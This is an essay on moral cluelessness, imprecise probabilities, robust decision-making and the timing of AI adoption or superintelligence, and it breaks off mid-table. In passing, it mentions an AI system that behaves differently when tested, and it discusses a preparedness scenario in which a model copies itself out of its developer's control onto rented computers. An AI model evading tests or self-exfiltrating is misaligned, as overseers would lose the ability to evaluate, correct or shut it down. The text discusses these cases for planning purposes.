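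In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of distant consequences is a problem for consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum named after Lenman's paper, summarizes the argument. It starts from the premise that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, so we have no idea what consequentialist reasons we have for doing anything. Since an adequate ethical theory has to guide us, the argument concludes that consequentialism is inadequate.

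The post replies that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can track it. That may defend consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help someone decide which AI project to fund. Giving up consequentialism would not solve the funder's problem either. As Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so nearly everyone has the problem to some degree.

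### Effects that fade and effects that cancel

Greaves thinks it is wrong to reply, as philosophers have long done, that distant effects are too small to matter. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared such effects to the furthest ripples on a pond after someone has thrown in a stone. In her counterexample, a woman walking home stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, so they delay or advance many other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, who does different things for a lifetime and affects the births of others, so the number of people whose identity depends on whether she stopped to help grows with each generation.

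Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects largely cancel out, but that what remains grows with the number of effects and will almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the old lady. If someone takes n steps, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the expected distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of n. It is about 80 after 10,000 steps and about 800 after a million.

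The reply that effects fade over time is especially awkward for people who want to steer AI for the sake of the far future. They are counting on their intended effects to last, so they can't also assume that their mistakes will fade. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can use the reply more consistently, and 8 billion lives are reason enough to care about AI policy. But an arms race could begin well within those decades, so even this person couldn't be sure whether some AI policies would do more good than harm.

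Greaves accepts that nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best, but denies that this should bother anyone deciding whether to help. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The person deciding should give the two stories equal probability, so the unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

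Her answer needs some version of the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose someone takes a book from a shelf, and an onlooker knows only that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half. If they are ten colours, it is one tenth. Greaves replies that people need only a restricted principle, even if nobody can yet state the restriction, and that doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret medical trials. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), likewise argues that practical rationality needs a principle of indifference. However, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*,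 a discussion note, argues that Greaves fails to separate the harmless cases from the troubling ones.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the troubling cases complex. In these cases, people have some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Because the reasons differ in kind, the two sides aren't symmetrical, and people aren't justified in assuming that they cancel out.

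Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. Saving those children also affects the population, which may grow because more people survive or shrink because parents who expect their children to live have fewer. Economists disagree about which effect is larger. They also disagree about whether a larger population would be good, since it puts more strain on the environment but may produce more inventions. Outside funding for health care may also make governments less inclined to provide it themselves. Any of these effects could be larger than the benefit to the children.

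Work on AI risk fits Greaves's description at least as well. Public warnings about AGI may lead to sensible regulation, but they may also persuade founders and investors that AGI is worth building. A laboratory that publishes a method for controlling its models may make everyone's models safer, or it may give other companies the confidence to release models they would otherwise have held back. We can't assume by symmetry that the good and bad effects cancel out in either case, because they come about through quite different mechanisms.

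Greaves and Mogensen suggest that a rational person's beliefs in this position would be better represented by a set of probability functions, each with its own precise numbers, than by a single probability for each possibility. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities, and such models have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). The range from 0.45 to 0.75 in the earlier example is a simple case. An expected value can be calculated from each function, but some of these values are positive and others are negative.

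Mogensen adds the maximality rule, which allows a person to prefer one action to another only if every member of the committee gives it the higher expected value. He then compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes a net for about $4.50, and the evaluator GiveWell put the average cost of saving a young child's life with nets at nearly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant one wish to a critically ill child. Mogensen argues that the long-run effects dominate both calculations, and that at least one reasonable member of the committee will favour Make-A-Wish, even though the nets look like the easy choice for someone who wants to do as much good as possible. Under the maximality rule, a purely impartial donor then has no reason to prefer the nets.

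He considers donors who respond by working on the far future directly, for example by spreading awareness of the dangers of AI. He thinks we lack good evidence that such work is effective.

Mogensen admits that he has no theory of how widely a person's probabilities should spread, so he appeals to intuition and thinks the burden of proof is on those who disagree. He also grants that the maximality rule has faults, and claims only that no rival is clearly better. A reader who thinks the evidence supports a range of 0.55 to 0.75, rather than one extending down to 0.45, can accept everything else he says and still favour the action. Whether to favour the action therefore depends heavily on the lower end of the range, and neither side has a good method for setting it.

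### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far, the person choosing has at least had a list of possible outcomes. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people who want to improve the whole future lack a complete one. They can't conceive of many of the futures that matter most, and they picture the others only vaguely. A diplomat in 1900 who wanted a peaceful century was in a similar position. He might have thought hard about alliances and naval budgets, but he could not have given a probability to nuclear deterrence, because the idea had not occurred to him.

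DiGiovanni calls this unawareness, and thinks it makes ordinary expected value unsuitable because the calculation needs a value for each outcome, and nobody can value an outcome they haven't imagined. He also doubts that intuition already accounts for the missing outcomes accurately enough. He instead proposes a version of expected value that explicitly includes what people are unaware of, and argues that under this version nobody can say that any strategy is better than another.

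People know something about how past surprises have gone, so they can't simply treat unknown possibilities as equally likely to be good or bad and assume they cancel out. That would work if people knew nothing at all about them. A campaigner who discovers that her warnings have helped AI companies raise money learns about one new effect. She also learns that her list of effects was less complete than she thought, and perhaps that it leaned towards the hopeful ones. She may have no idea how far to adjust for this, but the right adjustment is very unlikely to be exactly zero.

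This is the strongest form of cluelessness, but it may prove too much, because it applies equally to AI safety, malaria nets and research into cluelessness. It also concerns total consequences for everyone, at all times and places. A health minister who wants to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic in the next ten years has a narrower aim, and fewer unimagined futures affect whether she succeeds.

### Settling on a best guess

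Many people think we should just estimate the long-run effects as well as we can and pick the action with the highest expected value. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes this as the advice to "run the numbers". Greaves allows that it may be correct in the end, while Mogensen calls it naive. The person in the earlier example would settle on, say, p = 0.6, calculate an expected gain of 0.2 points, and act. On this view, she can use her estimate even though she might expect new evidence to change it a great deal.

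In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. His argument uses two bets on some event. Bet A pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Bet B pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If someone's probability for the event is the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50. The maximality rule then permits her to refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5. A person with a precise probability never refuses both, because A is worth taking below 0.6, B is worth taking above 0.4, and every probability falls in at least one of those ranges.

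One reply to Elga is that two choices can each be rational even if making both is not. But even if Elga is right that people should have a precise probability, he hasn't shown which one. Two advisers with the same evidence could settle on 0.48 and 0.6, and one would oppose the policy while the other supported it. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess* raises the alternative of suspending judgment and saying that the answer is indeterminate. A government can't do that for long because it has to adopt the policy or not, but it can admit that its reason for choosing is weak.

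### Familiar kinds of action, and ways back

Greaves raises a difficulty for her own account. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes, having children or giving up caffeine also involve reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed, and she suggests that someone who froze every time would have something wrong with them. Either people who feel clueless about charity are overreacting too, or she has missed the real source of their discomfort.

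In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues that even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act, statistical theory gives good grounds to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. People can follow strategies based on those patterns.

This reply supports premise 4 better for some AI measures than for others. Testing a product before selling it, hiring regulators who understand what they regulate, and protecting employees who report dangers all have long records in other industries, while helping one country win a race to superintelligence has none. Even the familiar measures may not work on AI, because a system that behaves differently when tested could defeat a method that works well for aircraft. The reply also gives little evidence about effects over centuries, which nobody has measured for any pattern of action. But for a government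 concerned with the next twenty years, it is decent evidence that p is above one half for the familiar measures.

Another reply is to favour actions that preserve the ability to correct course, which is the idea behind radical optionality. In the earlier example, suppose that when the action backfires, people notice in time to undo half the damage, so that it lowers the chance of a good outcome by half a point instead of a full point. The expected effect becomes p − 0.5(1 − p), which is about +0.18 points at p = 0.45 and about +0.63 at p = 0.75. The expected effect is now positive across the whole range.

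MacAskill's example of a reversible commitment is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. He thinks new laws and institutions for AI could similarly expire unless renewed.

The calculation depends on people noticing the damage and being able to repair it. At p = 0.45 they have to undo at least 18% of it, and if they manage only 10%, the sign is undetermined again. An expired law is easy to replace if the legislature still works and still wants what its predecessors wanted, but an arms race is harder to stop. Measures that keep some options open can also close others as a side effect. A country that builds up a lead in AI so that it can pause later may convince its rivals that they can't risk pausing.

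### Doing nothing

Doing nothing has consequences that stretch as far into the future as those of acting. If a government declines to test AI models, then different models reach the public, different companies succeed, and different people are born. In the example, if acting has an expected effect between −0.1 and +0.5 points compared with doing nothing, then doing nothing has an expected effect between −0.5 and +0.1 points compared with acting. So cluelessness about whether an action helps is not a reason to treat inaction as a safe default.

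By the same reasoning it gives no support to action, and premise 4 needs some support. Some people reply that if all the options are incomparable, they may as well do whatever they would have done before hearing the argument. That is permissible, but a weak basis for asking taxpayers for a billion dollars. If nobody can tell whether the money will make the long-run future better, taxpayers can fairly ask for something whose benefits they can see, such as a hospital.

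The debate is still open. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the cluelessness argument. Will Aldred and Toby Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it received 76 essays and that the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, saw some promise in the winning essays but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Two of the judges had written leading versions of the argument, so this is not strong evidence that the argument is right, but it does mean that its best-known defenders have yet to see an answer they accept.

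### Pascal's mugging

Another objection to expected value applies even when we know whether an action helps or harms. Suppose a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises in return to save a quadrillion lives by magic. The man thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true. A trillionth of a quadrillion is a thousand, so handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. If he hesitates, the stranger can promise to save more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and many people think it shows that we should not base our decisions on tiny probabilities of vast stakes.

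Some arguments for protecting the far future look like this. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates of the value of reducing the risk of human extinction. On a conservative projection of the future population, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies at least 10^16 lives to come. If people give a 1% chance to larger projections, which include settlers in other star systems and minds that run on computers, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. Anyone who accepts that figure could justify almost any expense with almost any account of how it might help.

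The case for steering AI doesn't have to rest on such numbers. Even the cautious panel of experts gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2039. Someone who thought AGI had only a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe would still put the risk by that date at about 1%, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The case can also be made by counting only the 8 billion people alive today, without considering other star systems.

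A single person's chance of making a difference is much smaller, but that alone doesn't make it a Pascal's mugging, because it may be a small share of a much larger effect. Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, saving 8 million lives in expectation. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for a ten-millionth of it, so her share of the reduction is one in ten billion, or 0.8 of a life in expectation. If everyone ignored chances below one in a billion, the ten million such donors needed to fund the programme would keep their money, and it would never start.

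The Pascal's mugging objection does apply when an AI project is worthwhile only if we count astronomical future populations. A donor can check this by redoing the calculation with only the people alive now. If the project still looks worthwhile, the objection doesn't apply. If its value depends on lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, she should doubt the size of the stakes. She should doubt even more that the project lowers the risk at all, because nobody could tell an action that lowers it by that amount from one that raises it.

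## What it means to do well across most futures

Careful adoption of AI could do more good than harm in most plausible futures, as its supporters often say, and still not be a net positive. A bet that usually pays off is a bad one if the occasional loss is large enough. Conversely, house insurance is sensible even though it leaves the buyer worse off in most futures, because most houses never burn down. To judge whether safe adoption is a net positive, people need a way to weigh good results in some futures against bad results in others. Decision theorists have several methods for this, which don't always give the same answer.

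### Four standards

By the simplest standard, an option does well if it does more good than harm in more than half of the possible futures. Another standard is expected value, the average of an option's results weighted by their probability. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

Minimax regret is less familiar. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the result of whichever option would have been best there:

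regret(option, future) = best score in that future − the option's score in that future

The rule is then to choose the option whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest. Someone who uses it wants to avoid finding later that a different choice would have been far better.

The numbers in the table below are invented. Each score shows how much better or worse an option does than holding off, so holding off scores 0 everywhere.

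| | A: AI stays an ordinary technology | B: AGI comes soon, and care decides the outcome | C: AGI comes late | D: AGI comes soon, and wide use makes disaster likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Holding off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe adoption | 8 | 120 | 9 | −100 |
| Adoption without safeguards | 10 | −50 | 6 | −200 |

The expected value of safe adoption is 0.40 × 8 + 0.25 × 120 + 0.30 × 9 − 0.05 × 100, or 30.9. Its largest regret is in D, where holding off would have been better by 100. Holding off has a larger maximum regret, in B, where people miss out on 120.

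| | Futures above 0 | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding off | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safe adoption | 3 of 4 | 30.9 | −100 | 100 |
| Adoption without safeguards | 2 of 4 | −16.7 | −200 | 200 |

Safe adoption comes out best on every standard except maximin, which favours holding off. It does better than holding off in three of the four futures, but it beats both alternatives only in B and C, because in A the safeguards cost slightly more than they save.

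One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. If safe adoption dominated both alternatives, it would win or tie on all four standards, and people wouldn't have to agree on the probabilities. In the table, it dominates neither alternative. To win under maximin, it would have to score above 0 in every future and so dominate holding off, which nobody can promise while D remains possible.

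### Faults in the rules

Maximin compares options only by their worst case, so it would still favour holding off even if the score for safe adoption in B rose from 120 to 12 million. Climate economists have the same difficulty when they use the rule to choose policies. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, describes the rule's recommendations as often too conservative.

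The maximin result also depends on scoring each option relative to holding off. Suppose we instead score how well the world is doing overall. Holding off leaves it at 500 in A and C, 450 in D, and 200 in B, where AGI arrives and few people have any experience of handling it. Adding the table's scores to these levels gives safe adoption a worst result of 320, against 200 for holding off, so maximin now favours safe adoption. The other three results stay the same because they depend only on differences between the options within each future. Someone who cites the worst case as a reason to hold off therefore has to show that holding off is safe.

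Minimax regret includes what people lose by holding off, but safe adoption comes out ahead only narrowly here. If safe adoption's loss in D were 121 instead of 100, holding off would have the smaller maximum regret. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the choice. Suppose a government considers banning all use of AI, including present uses, and the ban would score 30 in D, −130 in A, and 0 in B and C. The ban has a maximum regret of 140, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best score in D to 30, which raises safe adoption's regret there to 130. Holding off still has a maximum regret of 120, so it becomes the recommended choice.

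The statistician L. J. Savage, whose work made minimax regret well known, described other faults in the rule, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) summarise in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for RAND. The rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. In a group, one member's fear counts as much as a fear everybody shares, and members can get the result they want by lying about the weights they give to different futures.

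Some researchers minimise average regret instead. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose among climate policies and considers average regret as an alternative. Averaging is less sensitive to a single extreme case, but it implicitly assigns every future the same probability. An option's average regret equals a fixed number minus its average score, so ranking options by average regret is the same as ranking them by expected value with equal probabilities. In the table, this would raise the probability of D from 5% to 25%.

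### How likely would disaster have to be?

Expected value has a different weakness: it needs probabilities. One way to reduce this problem is to check how far a probability would have to move to change the answer.

If D doesn't happen, and A, B and C keep their relative probabilities, safe adoption is worth 37.8 on average. If D has probability q, the expected value is 37.8 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, which falls to zero when q is about 27%. So someone who thinks D has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 20% chance can both favour safe adoption over holding off. They would also both prefer it to adoption without safeguards, which does worse in D and on average across the other three futures.

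The threshold depends heavily on how bad D is. If safe adoption loses 1,000 there, the threshold is about 3.6%. If it loses 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, and the expected value at the original 5% is −464. Safe adoption remains positive in three futures out of four in all these cases, so doing well in most futures isn't enough to show that adoption is a good idea.

B contributes 30 of the 30.9 points of expected value. A and C together add 5.9, barely more than the 5 that D subtracts. If careful adoption made little difference when AGI came soon, and scored 12 in B instead of 120, the expected value would be 3.9, and D would need a probability of only about 9% to cancel it. Minimax regret would then favour holding off. People who think AI will stay an ordinary technology can support safe adoption for its modest benefits, but on these numbers the case for adopting safely rather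 than holding off depends mainly on the claim that experience with safeguards would help if AGI came soon.

### Deep uncertainty

Lempert and his co-authors took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and wrote the definition themselves. The three kinds of disagreement the definition covers all affect the table.

The most obvious disagreements are about probabilities. Forecasters who differ by decades about when AGI will come would give C very different probabilities. But two people could agree that AGI will come soon and still disagree about whether the world will look like B or D. One thinks that using AI teaches society to control it, while the other thinks that use mostly funds more dangerous systems. They have different models of what using AI does, so a better forecast of the date won't settle their disagreement. Two others might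 agree on the events in D but score them differently, because one counts only deaths and the other also counts the loss of self-government.

Maximin and minimax regret work without probabilities, but both still need scores, which depend on a model and on values. They therefore help with disagreement about probabilities, but not with disagreement about models or values.

### Robust Decision Making

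Lempert and colleagues proposed Robust Decision Making, a method for choosing policies under deep uncertainty. They call a policy robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. Analysts using the method start with a policy and look for futures in which it would fail, whereas analysts usually agree on the most likely future first and then look for the best policy in it.

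1. The analysts list the available policies, the uncertain facts outside anyone's control, the ways in which these might interact, and the measures by which different people would judge success.
2. They use a computer to generate hundreds or even millions of futures by combining the uncertain facts in different ways.
3. They run a candidate policy through all the futures and calculate its regret in each.
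4. They search for the futures in which the policy does badly and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.
6. When revision stops helping, they calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be before a different policy became the better choice.

Lempert and his co-authors demonstrated the method on the question of how the world could grow richer over the 21st century without ruining the environment. They adapted a simple simulation called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. Fixed policies did badly in some futures, so the researchers tried one that set targets for limiting pollution within ten years. They found simulated futures in which meeting the targets cost so much that the South's economy collapsed, so they added a "safety valve" under which governments would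 relax the targets if the annual cost went above 1% of GDP.

The revised policy did better, but it still had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures the team tested. In the worst of these, governments relaxed the targets, pollution in the South grew unchecked, and waves of epidemics followed. The best alternative for those 51 futures was to enforce fairly loose targets whatever the cost. But to prefer that alternative overall, a decision-maker would have to think each of the 51 nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would raise their combined probability from about 2% to a little under 20%. The 27% threshold for D is the same kind of measure, applied to safe adoption.

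Step 5 is probably the most useful for AI. Careful adopters could agree in advance to cut back their use when particular warning signs appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make planners revise their assumptions about slow progress, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. False alarms would sometimes make adopters cut back needlessly, so safe adoption might score 7, 100 and 8 in A, B and C, but its loss in D might shrink from 100 to 30. Its expected value would then fall slightly, from 30.9 to 28.7, while its largest regret would fall from 100 to 30, even with the original plan still among the options. Holding off would have the higher expected value only if the probability of D were above about 51%. Whether cutting back would limit the loss depends on how the use of AI leads to disaster in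 D, and on whether anyone notices the signs in time.

### Good enough for whom?

Robust Decision Making helps people find and improve policies, but they still need a standard for choosing among them. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, uses the example of flood defences. Testing different arrangements of walls across many futures may lead planners to one that nobody had considered, but they still have to decide whether to judge the arrangements by regret, by the chance of a flood, or by some other criterion.

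Doing well across most futures could mean robust satisficing. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. People seem to mean something close to this when they say that safe adoption does well in most futures.

Which option does well in the most futures depends on the minimum score that counts as satisfactory. If the minimum is 0, holding off is satisfactory in all four futures and safe adoption in only three. If the minimum is 5, safe adoption is still satisfactory in three, adoption without safeguards in two, and holding off in none. A cautious regulator that accepts 0 and an ambitious hospital that requires 5 could therefore apply the same rule to the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

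Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people are implicitly thinking about probabilities. A policy that works in three futures out of four sounds impressive, but not if the fourth has a 90% chance of happening. They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough option when they could look for the best one and count robustness among its merits. One answer is that people who disagree about probabilities or values can't agree on which option is best, but may still agree on results they could all live with. That is a good reason for a committee to use the rule, but it doesn't show that the chosen option is better than holding off.

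### Applying the method to AI

Leading AI companies publish frontier AI safety policies that set out which dangerous capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) uses Robust Decision Making to argue that these policies concentrate on prevention within individual companies and include too little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. For example, he says the policies have no explicit triggers or procedures for a case in which a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the danger is.

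Mengesha uses Robust Decision Making to raise useful questions about the policies, but he doesn't carry out the method, which would mean generating a set of futures and testing the policies against them. As a result, we can't tell from the paper how often the policies would fail or which revision would help most. His evidence comes from reading the policies and comparing AI with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, where institutions share procedures for reporting and responding to incidents.

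Mengesha's remedy is also only a proposal. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, called a Scenario Response Registry. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan for every crisis in it, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha admits that organisations could file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone feel better prepared than they are.

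In the August 2026 pilot study *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues planned a grid of 28 crisis scenarios and 65 capabilities a government might need. The scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each combination, they asked whether the capability would be relevant, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what harm it might do to others. They then compared the results under five decision rules.

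The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this held up in a larger study, a government could start building both before choosing a rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis without causing serious harm elsewhere. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%. The researchers put little weight on the particular rankings because they made the ratings themselves and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

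The two papers are about preparing for crises, so they are evidence about steering. Neither tests whether hospitals, firms or government departments should adopt AI. A study of that question would have to compare safe adoption, adoption without safeguards and holding off across many futures, and include how adoption affects AI development.

### Counting futures

"Three futures out of four" depends on how we divide the possibilities. A critic could split D by the cause of the disaster, into an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack, a seizure of power and a misaligned system. Safe adoption would then be positive in three futures out of seven. If a supporter instead split A into slow, moderate and fast economic growth and left D whole, it would be positive in five out of six. Neither split changes the world or the policy. This is the same problem as with the book covers, where the chance of picking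 a red one depends on how many colours are on the list.

Weighting the futures by probability solves the problem of division, because the pieces of D add up to 5% however many there are, but it still ignores the size of the gains and losses. If "most futures" means futures that together have more than half of the probability, safe adoption passes with 95%. But adoption without safeguards also passes, because A and C together have a probability of 70%, even though its expected value is −16.7. Anyone who has the probabilities and scores may as well calculate the expected value.

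Generating more futures by computer doesn't remove the problem. The policy failed in 51 of Lempert's 2,278 futures, but that doesn't mean it had a 2% chance of failing. The team spread its runs evenly over the ranges it had chosen for the uncertain facts, and different ranges would have given a different share. So the researchers asked how likely the failures would have to be, and left readers to judge whether they were that likely.

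Rules based on the worst case have a similar problem, because the worst future tends to become more extreme as analysts divide the futures more finely. Suppose the −100 in D is an average, and safe adoption has a nine in ten chance of losing 20 there and a one in ten chance of losing 820. Dividing D into these two futures leaves the expected value at 30.9, but the largest regret of safe adoption rises to 820, so minimax regret now favours holding off.

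### Who chooses the futures

Whoever draws up the list of futures has a lot of influence over the result. The US government once used 15 national scenarios to work out which capabilities its emergency services needed. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards it. A company that sells AI could similarly test its plans against many futures in which AI is useful and hardly any in which it is dangerous, and a campaign against AI could do the reverse.

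Bias can also enter through the model. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a detailed simulation of the world economy, but its equations assume that markets will work well throughout the century, so it can't produce a future in which markets and institutions break down. Analysts who used it alone couldn't find out whether a policy would prevent such a breakdown. An economic model of AI adoption that left out accidents would have the same fault.

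Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this bias by choosing the dimensions of their scenarios in advance, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether an AI system acts without human approval, and then looking for a scenario to fit each combination. This makes their choices easier to inspect but doesn't eliminate them. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe one, which is reasonable for crisis planning but would be unfair in a test of whether to adopt AI. They also gave every scenario equal weight, and they acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library therefore acts as a hidden weighting.

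A better safeguard is to let opponents add futures. Lempert and his co-authors recommend including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one, which analysts can remove later. This is good advice for finding weaknesses in a policy, but it is riskier when the group will choose by maximin or minimax regret, since a single far-fetched disaster can decide the choice. With expected value, opponents can add any future, but they have to defend a probability for it.

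### Futures nobody has imagined

Even a fair list contains only futures that somebody has thought of. DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness applies here, because a policy can pass every test and then fail for a reason none of them covered. The British government's risk register put pandemic influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020. Planning for it was reasonable, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

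Lempert's team asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises that might defeat the safety-valve policy. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a later generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared about nothing familiar to us. The policy still did fairly well. But when the researchers repeated the full calculation with the breakthrough included, an alternative became better once the futures in which the policy failed were about five times as likely as the others. Without the breakthrough, they had to be nearly ten times as likely. The researchers admit that with more time, or a more flexible model, the experts would undoubtedly have found surprises that called the policy into question. The exercise also couldn't test the policy against surprises that nobody had imagined.

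Some preparations are useful even when nobody has predicted the cause of the trouble. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a model that copies itself to rented computers. A government doesn't need to agree on how likely this is, or why it would happen, before asking who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. A hospital or firm that adopts AI can prepare in a similar way by keeping its old procedures usable and its staff practised in them. Going back to those procedures would stop many kinds of unforeseen harm, if somebody notices the harm and it hasn't already spread beyond the organisation.

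## What is lost by going without AI

According to premise 5, people lose something by going without AI, but how much they lose depends on the kind of AI. A clinic that turns down a tool for reading scans may miss some tumours. Under the most hopeful forecasts, turning down superintelligence could mean going without a cure for ageing. The largest estimates of loss are for superintelligence, but the best measurements are of ordinary tools, so it is easy to treat evidence about ordinary tools as if it supported the estimates for superintelligence.

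### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which critics of AI companies sometimes compare it. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation he can expect to live only a few more months. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could find treatments for both.

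He starts by comparing launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. If people face a constant yearly death rate m, they live for another 1/m years on average. Call the death rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one, and the quality of life q0 before and q1 after. Never launching gives each person q0/m0 years, adjusted for quality. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching therefore gives people now alive the longer expected life, adjusted for quality, if

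x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's people are older than 30 or so. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

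A limit of 97% means that a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone passes the test. The expected life is 0.04 × 1,400, or 56 years, which is more than 40. Doubting the cure for ageing lowers the limit less than one might expect, because a small chance of an enormous gain still dominates the average. Someone who gives the cure a 10% chance, and otherwise expects 60 years, expects 194 years on average if the launch succeeds, which puts the limit at 79%.

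The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A patient decides for himself, and if he dies his family lives on. A company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for 8 billion people, who would all die if it went wrong. Those people's interests also differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, who are better able to wait.

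Some people also think about 70 years is a full life and more would add little. On that view the launch should come much later, because the young would risk losing their 70 years for little in return. Bostrom suspects they are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

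### Choosing the date

A patient can also postpone an operation, hoping surgeons will find a safer method. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the same rate. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the lower risk improves people's chances more than that year's deaths reduce them.

Suppose the risk of annihilation is 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. After a year the risk is 45%, so the chance of surviving the launch rises to 55%, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. A person's chance of living through both the year and the launch is 0.975 × 0.55, or about 54%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is only 10%, a year's research lowers it by one percentage point, which doesn't make up for the 2.5% who die. On these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%.

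The table gives some of Bostrom's results for how long to wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
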